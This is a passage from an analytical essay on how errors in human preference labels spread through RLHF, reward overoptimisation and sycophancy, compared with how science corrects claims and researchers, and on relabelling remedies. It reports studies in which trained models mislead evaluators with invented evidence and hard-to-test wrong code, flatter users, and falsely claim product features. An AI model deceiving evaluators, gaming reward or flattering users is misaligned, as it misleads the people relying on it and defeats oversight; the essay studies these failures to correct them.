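Real labels contain both kinds of error, and the mixture matters more than the total. In another experiment, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing the labels on pairs with the clearest difference in quality led the small reward model to change its preference on 23% of pairs. Reversing them on the closest pairs led it to change 40%, nearly as many as when the labels were pure noise. The noise that Aouad and colleagues added also fell mostly on close pairs, but at worst it made the label on a close pair random. Wu reversed the label on every close pair, so the model was consistently trained toward the wrong answer. That probably explains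 much of the difference in damage, although the two experiments measured different things.

A study by Wu suggests that raters can explain a choice without judging the responses again, so asking for explanations may not catch their mistakes. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and give reasons. In 200 trials, Wu secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of these trials they did not notice. One participant praised the substituted response as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. The online participants had little at stake and could no longer see the two responses side by side, so the result is weak evidence about experts reading carefully in their own field.

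A shared error can also enter the data without any rater making it. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by manual inspection months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

If a developer deleted the supplement label and trained again, the new reward model would probably behave almost identically. Its weights would still reflect the way of judging that the raters share, including any tendency to trust a confident tone. To correct the model, the developer would have to change how the raters judge or find the labels that share the fault.

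### How optimisation enlarges a shared error

When 60% of raters prefer the wrong analysis, how often the trained policy gives it depends on how hard the developer optimises, and the figure need not be close to 60%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual training objective, including its penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each output's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the results to sum to one.

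For two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds by e^(βΔ). If raters split 60/40 in favour of the wrong analysis, its lead is Δ = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the starting model gives each analysis half the time, β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. At β = 5 the policy gives the wrong analysis 88% of the time, and at β = 10, 98% of the time. When most raters are right, training makes the correct answer more likely in the same way, which is a large part of why this kind of training works. If 75% of the labels are correct, as in the earlier example, β = 3 makes the policy right 96% of the time.

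Best-of-n sampling returns whichever of n answers the reward model scores highest, however small the margin. If the confident analysis scores even slightly higher than the cautious one, the user sees a cautious analysis only when all n samples are cautious. With five samples, that happens about 3% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a user's false belief,

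change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr),

where the covariance (a measure of whether two quantities rise together) and the average are taken over the starting model's outputs. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when outputs that show it are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. Under weak optimisation, one can simply compare the average scores of outputs with and without the behaviour. Stronger optimisation gives more influence to the few highest scores, so a handful of unusual outputs can reverse the direction of change.

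The result also implies that, for behaviours that are either present or absent, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. Training therefore has little effect on something the model almost never does, at least until the optimisation is strong enough to make rare outputs matter. For example, if a model almost always gives the same answer to a factual question whatever the user believes, there is little sycophancy for training to amplify.

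Shapira and colleagues found that scores favoured agreement on a substantial fraction of prompts. The effect can also reach released products. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

### When the score rises and quality falls

In the examples so far, the raters already preferred the wrong answer. A reward model can also cause trouble when it ranks almost every ordinary output correctly. This is usually called *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

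*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model produces a good output (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the good output above the mediocre one, but it gives the bad output the highest score because of a superficial feature. Someone who checked a few dozen ordinary outputs might never see the problem. Best-of-n sampling from this model gives the following results.

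| Samples (n) | Chance that the selected output is the bad one | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

At first, selection mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. After four samples, the growing chance of finding a bad output outweighs that benefit, even though the average score keeps rising.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the 100,000 comparisons it produced and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the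 gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score's gain followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gain is greatest at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance it has disappeared, and the outputs are no better than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict what would happen with 60,000. They calculated the KL divergence with the faulty formula from the 2020 summarisation paper, but this cannot have created the decline, because the formula still puts larger values of n further along the scale.

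Their explanation depends on the difference between random and systematic error. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then on average each point of proxy score gained would bring

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true score, where Var is the variance. If the noise varied as much as the quality did, half of every apparent gain would be real. The true score would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. Random noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the decline, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike any in the labelled data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy learned to reward length. The policy then wrote answers far longer than any the judge had compared, for which the rule no longer held.

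Errors in a reward model do not always make quality decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score makes the scores wrong but leaves the order of outputs unchanged, so selecting by them does no harm. It also describes research that found conditions under which quality improves steadily, falls immediately, or falls before it improves. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the outputs that optimisation makes more common.

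Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula that fits reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference labels. It used GPT-4's comparisons of the outputs instead of the gold score. Developers can collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model as the policy changes, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline with diminishing returns.

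Another remedy is to collect more labels at the outset. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much this can help. If true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average gain cannot exceed

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The limit from the labels arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this simplified setting, reveal nothing about the others. The best the policy can do is choose the finest suitable response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. With p = 1, doubling the labels from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the limit from about 5.2 standard deviations to 5.3. Their experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters fitted this slow growth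 well.

The formula also suggests how far to optimise. If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer wastes information in the labels, and if K is much larger, the policy may start to exploit the reward model's errors. But the calculation assumes that the judge who produced the labels makes only random errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment has the same gap, since it could not capture labellers who choose an output that only appears to be what they want. Detecting such mistakes requires comparing human judgments with correct answers.

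### When people are the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made that comparison on two tasks with known answers. For question answering they used QuALITY, a dataset of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. For programming they used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each.

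They trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

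For each task, evaluators then judged outputs on 250 questions from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students judging programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgments.

| Result | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
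|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the Chatbot Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of outputs, worse than a coin toss.

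Carelessness does not explain the change, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The wrong outputs themselves had changed. Before training, the model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

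Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train models with the correct answers as the reward. With this accurate reward, correctness improved, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than today's, and gave evaluators little time. An evaluator with an afternoon could have searched the passage for the invented quotations. The experiment therefore shows what happens when judges are rushed, which is common in large-scale labelling but less so when experts review research. It also casts doubt on a standard safeguard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to test the finished system with new human judgments, among other checks, rather than trust a high reward score, but new human judgments were what went wrong in this experiment.

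Later studies found a similar gap between approval and usefulness. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise shoppers, using another language model to play both the shopper and the judge. A purchase that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. When the judge rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while the shoppers' average score fell below 0, the score for buying nothing. For instance, the trained chatbot falsely claimed that a television had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Showing the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating greatly reduced the problem.

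*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on feedback, over 80% of a model's responses received the highest rating. On a shopping benchmark, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false.

### Why the remaining errors are hard to find

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 80 with flaws that raters can easily see and 20 with flaws that are hard to see. The raters catch 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 74 answers in all. Training makes the answers they catch less common. If each group shrinks by the share that raters catch, 8 answers with easily seen flaws and 18 with hard-to-see flaws remain.

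The model now makes 26 errors instead of 100, but hidden flaws account for 69% of its errors, up from 20%, and the raters would catch only 35% of the remaining 26. A second round with the same raters leaves 17 errors, of which they would catch about 14%. In the toy calculation for published errors, these rounds would be like later checks that overlap heavily with the first.

This is the favourable case, because it assumes correct answers replace the errors that disappear. The policy can also earn approval by making a wrong answer more convincing. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose with almost no gain in correctness, so the models must have done this at least some of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to concentrate the errors in AI-generated alignment research in the places where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

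The flaws in published papers are likewise the ones referees missed. But a replication or a failed attempt to use the result tests the paper in a different way, while further training against the same reward model only repeats the same test.

The third premise is therefore too simple as it stands, because it suggests that each update depends on a separate judgment. A better version would be:

3. A training update rests on the standard of judgment that the raters shared when they made their labels, as far as the reward model has learned it. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between raters but keeps those they share, and further optimisation can make the shared errors more common in the model's outputs for as long as nobody revises the standard.

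## Correcting a claim and correcting the one who made it

When the larger trial refutes the supplement study's claim, the researchers who made it keep their jobs and their usual way of analysing data. The refutation does not stop them from reporting the best of twenty measures again next year. Most post-publication correction likewise applies to claims. A training update instead changes the model that produces the claims, and leaves the analyses it has already written unchanged.

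The counter-argument has so far compared the slow correction of papers with the quick correction of a model. A defender of the precedent can object that these are different things, because the scientific counterpart of a model update is whatever shapes researchers. Supervisors teach students how to analyse data, committees decide whom to hire, and universities decide whom to promote. They judge early, on the evidence they have, and seldom revisit their decisions. A department that gave someone a permanent post because of the supplement paper won't normally withdraw the post when the paper fails to replicate. If science has done well with researchers shaped by early judgments, perhaps AI training can too.

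The objection is right about what to compare. Whether that comparison supports the precedent depends on how well early judgments shape researchers and whether anything corrects them later.

### How careless methods can spread

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a scientific community in which careers depend on publications. Nobody in the simulation cheats or even responds to incentives. Labs differ in their methods, and those that publish most pass their methods on, as when a successful professor's students start their own labs.

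The simulation has 100 labs. At each step a lab may test a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true, and it can publish only if the result is positive. In the main runs every lab detects 80% of the true hypotheses it tests (its power, W). Labs differ in effort, e, which runs from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work:

chance of starting a study = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

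false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

After each step the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten more and copies the one that has earned the most from its publications. The new lab inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change.

All labs start with an effort of 75. The formulas show why that does not last.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
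|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A lab that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes two and a half times as much, mostly because it finds more effects that do not exist. Over a million steps, selection drove effort down towards the minimum.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, on terms that should have favoured careful labs. Journals published every replication, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what the publication had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, labs' effort fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

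A rough calculation shows how such a harsh penalty can fail. If each false paper has a 10% chance of exposure, then in the first two rows of the table, the careful lab has about three false papers and the careless lab about 14. After penalties, the careful lab does better on average, scoring −22 against −120. But a careless lab still has a 23% chance that nobody exposes any of its 14 false papers. If five of the ten labs in the draw are careless, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them escapes exposure, and with 20 papers and no penalties it outscores every careful lab. The job market in the simulation copies the highest-scoring lab in the draw, so average scores have little effect on which labs are copied.

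In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) tested the simulation itself. Kohrt wrote a new program from the published description, without first looking at the original code, and most of the results matched. One differed because of a coding error in the original runs where labs could change how often they replicated others' work. With the error fixed, replication became very common for a time, since a careless replication was easy to publish. As effort fell further, careless new research brought labs more reward, and replication declined again. The main conclusion still held, but the error had gone uncorrected for more than six years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught it.

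A simulation can show that a mechanism would work, but not that it explains real laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published from 1960 onwards. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over five decades, even though methodologists complained about the problem throughout. They also cite a count showing that evolutionary biologists newly recruited by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and accept that many scientists do rigorous work and that careers depend on more than the number of papers.

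Even with those reservations, the simulation weakens the defender's case. If hiring corresponds to an update, then the part of science most like AI training may be one of its weaker parts, and something else must explain why science works as well as it does. One possible explanation is that the later exposure of an error does eventually affect the people responsible for it.

### What happens to researchers after a retraction

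Retraction is the easiest kind of exposure to study because it has a date. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) asked whether a retraction damages the standing of an author's earlier papers. They took 667 retracted papers and traced about 45,000 earlier publications by 1,737 of their authors, none of whom had a second retraction. They compared each earlier publication with papers from the same field and year that had been cited at almost the same rate until the retraction.

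When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9%. The loss was 4.7% in the first two years and 12.5% after five years or more. Each paper lost few citations, but an author had about 26 earlier papers, so the combined loss of 2.4 citations a year was close to the 2.9 lost by the retracted paper. Lu and colleagues found no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. Readers may be rewarding honesty, or the mistakes that authors report may be more innocent.

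Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, compared faculty members who had a paper retracted with similar authors who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier articles fell by about 10%. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that readers infer from the retraction that the author's work was mediocre all along. If so, scientists sometimes revise their judgment of a person because one of that person's claims was later retracted.

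Citations measure reputation, and a researcher can lose some of it without changing how they work. After an official finding of misconduct, many also publish less and receive less funding. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014) tracked senior scientists before and after the US Office of Research Integrity found misconduct. Of 44 who had published in the three years before the finding, 24 published nothing in the three years after it. A second search, which did not depend on the scientists staying at the same institution, found a median fall in output of 91.8%. Their National Institutes of Health funding fell from $23.2 million in the five years before the findings to $6.8 million in the five years after. Funding had begun to fall before the findings came out, and the study had no comparison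 group, so the findings may not explain all of the decline. A few scientists published as much as before or more, and most of these had not falsified or fabricated data.

Careers can also end without an official finding. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) linked a large database of retractions to publication records and found that authors, especially less experienced ones, often leave scientific publishing after a retraction.

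So science does correct some of the researchers who make mistaken claims, but not many. In Lu and colleagues' data, journals retracted about 14 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, and most retractions involve misconduct. Mistaken papers usually either fail to replicate or are never tested. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, whereas failed replications hardly change them. If a failed replication hardly changes readers' view of a claim, it is unlikely to change their view of the researcher who made it.

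### Taking care before anyone checks

Punishing a few people could still improve the work of many, because the others can anticipate being punished too. Suppose a researcher gains one unit by publishing a lucky result and loses twenty if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is above 5%, publishing brings an expected net loss. The researcher can work this out years before anyone attempts a replication, and may take more care even if nobody ever does. Lu and colleagues suggest that fear of the citation penalty discourages false results, but they did not test this.

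Some economics journals began to require authors to share their data, which makes reanalysis easier. Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2023) used 20,121 estimates from 24 journals to compare how results changed in journals that adopted the rule and in those that did not. The rule led to a large fall in reported statistical significance. Authors who expected scrutiny may have stopped pushing their results over the threshold for significance, though the rule could also have changed which papers they sent to these journals. Some economists who have looked for such an effect have not found one.

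The simulated labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model could not anticipate anything. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, added a crude form of anticipation to the simulation. Auditors occasionally examined an established lab's whole record and closed the lab if its false-positive rate was in the worst third. Audited labs that survived raised their effort, and so did the labs they had come from or given rise to, on the assumption that they feared being next.

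| Audits in the simulation | Runs that avoided the collapse in quality |
|---|---|
| No audits | 0.2% |
| Bad labs close, but no lab raises its effort | 0.4% |
| Bad labs close, and audited and related labs raise their effort by 5 points | 71% |
| No labs close, but audited and related labs raise their effort by 5 points | 90% |
| Bad labs close, and audited and related labs raise their effort by 10 points | 9% |

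Removing bad labs did almost nothing, because other careless labs took their place. Nearly all the benefit came from labs that changed their methods and kept operating. Labs that raised their effort too far published so little that careless rivals displaced them. Barnett and colleagues assumed that labs would respond to audits, so the simulation is not evidence that real ones would. The audits also failed completely when the labs started at an effort of 50 or less, which may be more realistic.

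A model in training does not have this kind of foresight about its own rewards. The score that drives today's update does not include a penalty that might arrive in six years. The model may have learned a great deal about replication from its training text, and it may write more carefully if a prompt mentions that someone will rerun the analysis. But that tendency is also part of its weights, so further updates can weaken it if raters keep preferring the confident analysis.

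There is an exception when a developer has penalised many analyses after their claims failed. The updates may make similar analyses less likely, including ones that nobody will ever check. This would look like anticipating a penalty, although it would depend on penalties the developer had already applied. The model might also learn something narrower, such as avoiding only the statistical errors that earlier checks exposed, or taking care only when a prompt hints at a check, much as some researchers are careful only with results they expect others to test.

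### A fabricated result and a bad habit

Correcting the producer matters more for some kinds of error than for others. If one of the supplement researchers invents the data for a single paper and otherwise works honestly, most of the damage is over once the journal retracts the paper and people stop relying on it. A misconduct finding may also end the researcher's career, which protects the public from further fabrication, but the researcher might never have fabricated data again.

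Suppose a colleague measures twenty things in every paper and reports the best one, honestly believing this is sound. If the measures are independent and the treatments do nothing, each paper has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one apparent success. Ten such papers will contain about six false claims. Other laboratories might refute two of them, but the other four would remain in the literature, and the colleague would use the same method in an eleventh paper. Journals seldom retract honest mistakes, so the penalties Lu and colleagues measured are unlikely to apply. The colleague may well win promotion and teach the method to students.

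Science therefore corrects people most forcefully for fabrication, even though withdrawing the claim may be nearly enough in those cases. It corrects them least for poor research habits, which remain after a claim is withdrawn. Teaching, rules such as compulsory data sharing, and the knowledge that a rival may check the work closely probably do more to restrain those habits.

For a model, even the first case becomes the second. A person may fabricate once and never again, but the weights that produced a fabricated result will produce others at the same rate under the same conditions. If a model invents data in one analysis out of 10,000 and writes a million analyses a year, it will produce about 100 fabrications. Withdrawing the one that somebody noticed leaves the rest in place, and the same weights will produce about 100 more the next year.

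### Checking the outputs of an unchanged model

Other researchers can replicate, criticise and withdraw an AI system's findings as they do human ones. The institutions that Törnberg proposes, which would treat publication as provisional, could do this without changing the model's weights. That would protect readers, and for some purposes it may be enough, but the checking would have to continue for as long as the model stayed in use. If 20% of its analyses are flawed and later checks catch four-fifths of those, 40 flawed analyses in every 1,000 go uncaught, and that rate stays the same from year to year.

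The checks would probably also be less independent than they are in science. Researchers have had different teachers and compete with one another, so someone without the twenty-measures habit is likely to come across a result that depends on it. Copies of one model share their weights, so if one copy writes the analysis and another checks it, both may miss the same fault, as in the earlier example where five overlapping checks found no more than one would have. But a developer who can correct the weights fixes every copy at once, whereas a bad method in science may persist until its users retire.

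A delayed penalty might work better in training than in the simulated job market. The average score is −22 for the careful lab and −120 for the careless one, so an algorithm that follows the average would move towards care, while a procedure that kept only the highest scorer would still usually pick a careless lab that had escaped the penalty. But someone has to find the failures and feed them back into training, which retracting a model's paper does not do by itself.

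Science also shapes researchers largely through early judgments and often leaves their bad habits alone, so the counter-argument fails if it means that science reliably corrects its researchers and AI training merely lacks an equivalent. Science can tolerate those habits because other people keep testing the claims and many researchers work with those tests in mind. Its record supports using fallible producers, including models trained on one-time judgments, when others keep checking what they produce. It gives no reason to trust such a model's outputs without those checks. If the fault lies in the model's dispositions, a later correction has to change the model's weights as well as the published claim.

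## Relabelling past data and updating the judge

One way to change a model's weights after a judgment turns out to be wrong is retrospective relabelling, which means correcting the training record and training again. If the developer has kept the rater's choice between the two supplement analyses, someone can reverse it when the larger trial's results show it was wrong, and the next reward model will learn from the corrected label.

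Researchers also use the word "relabelling" for two other practices, rescoring and hindsight relabelling, which can leave every mistaken judgment in place.

### Relabelling that corrects nothing

PEBBLE, a 2021 method for training simulated robots on human preferences, stores everything the robot has done along with the reward model's score for it. Whenever new preference labels change the reward model, PEBBLE rescores all of this data. Otherwise the robot would keep learning from outdated scores.

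Rescoring takes little effort because nobody has to look at the old behaviour again, but the new scores are only as accurate as the new reward model. If the new labels come from raters who also trust a confident tone, rescoring makes the stored scores reflect that mistake more consistently. Rescoring is also less useful in ordinary RLHF, where methods such as PPO train on outputs the policy has just generated and then discard them. The preference labels are usually the record worth correcting in that case.

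Hindsight relabelling reuses an attempt at one goal as an attempt at another. Suppose a robot arm is meant to push a puck to one spot but pushes it to a different one. Hindsight Experience Replay, a method from 2017, stores the attempt a second time as a successful push to the place where the puck ended up. Both records are accurate because they have different goals.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, use hindsight to divide credit among the steps of a long task. A model that shops online may take a dozen steps and receive one reward at the end, with no sign of which steps earned it. Their method goes back to each step, adds the final outcome to the prompt, and computes how likely the model would have been to take that step knowing the outcome. It divides this by the original likelihood, then by the average of that ratio over the whole attempt. The result, kept within fixed limits,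 is a weight ρ, and

credit for step t = ρ × γ^(T−t) × R,

where R is the final reward, T is the number of steps, and γ is a discount that shrinks the credit for early steps. Suppose a four-step attempt earns R = 1, and the ratios are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1, so before any discount or limit the first step gets a credit of 2 and the last gets 0.5.

The method seems to help. On WebShop, a simulated online store, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 79.43% of its tasks, 5.6 percentage points above the published figure for a similar method without the hindsight weights. But R never changes, so if the shopper's purchase was a mistake but still earned a reward of 1, the method gives the most credit to the steps that best fit the mistaken purchase.

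A failed replication matters to science because it is new evidence about an old claim. Correcting a wrong label uses new evidence in the same way, as does rescoring with a more accurate reward model. Hindsight relabelling can teach a model more from each attempt, but it does not recheck the original verdict.

### From a wrong label to a new model

To correct wrong labels, a developer has to keep a record of the judgments, find the suspect ones, have them judged again, refit the reward model and retrain the policy.

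A developer who keeps only the finished reward model has no past judgments to correct. The record of each judgment should include the prompt, both responses and the rater's choice. It should also show who the rater was and what instructions and evidence they had, because judgments made under the same instructions may share the same error.

Judging a pair again is useful only if the new judge has something the first one lacked, such as more time, a specialist's knowledge or the results of the larger trial. Returning the pairs to the same pool of raters can make the labels worse, because a majority vote strengthens any mistake that most raters share. The new judges should also decide before they see the old label, since most participants in Wu's study did not notice when they were defending a choice they had never made.

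The developer can then refit the reward model without correcting every label. Suppose 10,000 labels compare a confident, wrong analysis with a cautious, right one, and 6,000 of them mark the wrong one as better. The table shows the effect of correcting some of those 6,000. It uses the earlier formulas, a starting model that produces each analysis half the time, and an optimisation strength of β = 5.

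| Wrong labels corrected | Right analysis's lead in score | How often the trained policy gives the wrong analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 | 88% |
| 500 | −0.20 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 0.20 | 27% |
| 3,000 | 0.85 | 1% |

After 500 corrections, the policy is still wrong most of the time. Once the developer has corrected more than 1,000 labels, the right analysis scores higher, and optimisation amplifies the correction just as it had amplified the error. Correcting half of the wrong labels nearly eliminates the wrong analysis.

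Finally, the developer trains the policy against the new reward model. Starting again from the original model avoids carrying over the effects of the old labels. Continuing from the current policy takes less compute, but its weights already reflect those labels, and undoing that is a separate problem.

If the developer relabels the past data and refits the judge, every score that depended on the wrong labels is recalculated. Most corrections in science are less thorough. When a paper is retracted, researchers don't usually redo the papers that relied on it, and few later citations acknowledge the retraction.

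### Finding the suspect labels

New evidence sometimes makes a mistaken label easy to find. When the larger trial's results are published, the developer can search the record for the supplement and reverse the rater's choice. That change alone would barely affect the reward model, and the search would miss labels on other subjects where raters also favoured a confident tone.

A common way to find errors is to look for labels that fit badly with the rest. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) tests this on an email spam filter, with 10% of its training labels reversed at random. For each email, it estimates how much worse the filter would predict that email's label if trained without it. A large difference means that little else in the data supports the label. In the simulation, checking the emails with the largest differences first repaired the data with fewer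 checks than choosing emails at random or starting with those the filter predicted worst.

This works because most of the labels are right. But if a confident tone has misled 60% of raters, the labels that fit badly with the rest are the correct ones. A developer who relied on this method would spend the checking budget on correct labels and might reverse some of them.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, avoid this problem by comparing the training labels with a small set of trusted ones. For each training label, they estimate how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if training gave that label slightly more weight:

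influence = −(gradient of trusted loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the label's loss).

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the weights would move if the label counted slightly more in training. If that movement reduces the trusted loss, the label's influence is negative and the label is helpful, while a positive influence marks it as suspect.

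To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. In one experiment they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The trusted set for the first experiment was 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and for the second it was 171 in which the preferred answer was helpful and free of flattery.

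Given a random pair of one reversed label and one untouched label, the method ranked the reversed one as more suspect about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Simpler methods, based on the reward model's uncertainty or on an example's distance from the trusted ones, were right about 60% of the time.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original dataset, without reversing any labels, and asked people to examine the 100 most suspect ones. These reviewers judged 47 wrong and 38 right, and called the other 15 ties. In a random sample of 100 labels, they judged 13 wrong.

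A person working from the list would therefore find wrong labels more than three times as fast as one checking at random. A person still has to check each label, because automatically reversing all 100 would fix 47 and make 38 correct labels wrong. There may also be far more errors than anyone can check. If 13% of 15,000 labels are wrong, there are 1,950 errors, and the first 100 checks find 47 of them.

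The bigger difficulty is choosing the trusted set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but they had to suit the task. When Min and colleagues took trusted comparisons from another dataset, the method ranked the reversed label as more suspect only 62% of the time. They also already knew they were looking for a bias towards length, so they chose short, helpful answers. A developer who has never suspected that raters trust a confident tone would have no reason to collect good answers written in a cautious tone.

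### Fresh labels and a judge that keeps up

Developers can also leave the old labels unchanged and keep adding new ones. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a roughly weekly cycle in which people compared answers from the latest models, and the researchers added these comparisons to the existing ones. They then trained a new reward model on all the comparisons and used it to train a new policy.

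Fresh labels cover the kinds of output that the policy has recently started to produce, where an old reward model is most likely to go wrong. They can also offset old mistakes, but this takes more labels than correcting the mistakes directly. In the example with 6,000 wrong labels and 4,000 right ones, correcting 1,000 of the wrong labels produces a tie. If fresh labels are right 75% of the time, the developer needs 4,000 of them to get the same result. If the new raters share the old raters' mistake, adding more of their labels won't correct it.

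*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) compares a judge that received new evidence during training with one that did not. The policy, a 27-billion-parameter model, proposes changes to a small language model's training, such as a different learning-rate schedule. A proposal's true gain is how much it reduces the small model's prediction error compared with a reference version.

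Measuring that gain requires training the small model from scratch. Lin and colleagues estimate that measuring 25,600 proposals, a plausible number for one reinforcement learning run, would cost over $16 million at 45 GPU-hours each. So they had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, predict the gains, and built the reward from its predictions. This judge's weights stayed fixed, but its prompt contained the results of 100 real experiments.

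In the recalibrated version, Lin and colleagues paused training after steps 16, 40, 64 and 96. Each time, they carried out 31 to 38 of the proposals the judge had rated highly and added the measured gains to the judge's prompt. In the static version, the judge kept its original 100 results throughout.

The researchers then tested both versions of the judge on 60 new situations. The policy made four proposals for each situation, and the researchers carried out all of them without adding the results to either judge's prompt. Sign agreement is the share of proposals that the judge correctly placed above or below their group's average. Wrong reinforcement is the share of proposals the judge placed above average that were actually below it. Training makes these proposals more likely when it should make them less likely.

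| Measure | Step 16 | Step 64 | Step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement, static judge | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Sign agreement, recalibrated judge | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Wrong reinforcement, static judge | 18% | 46% | 55% |
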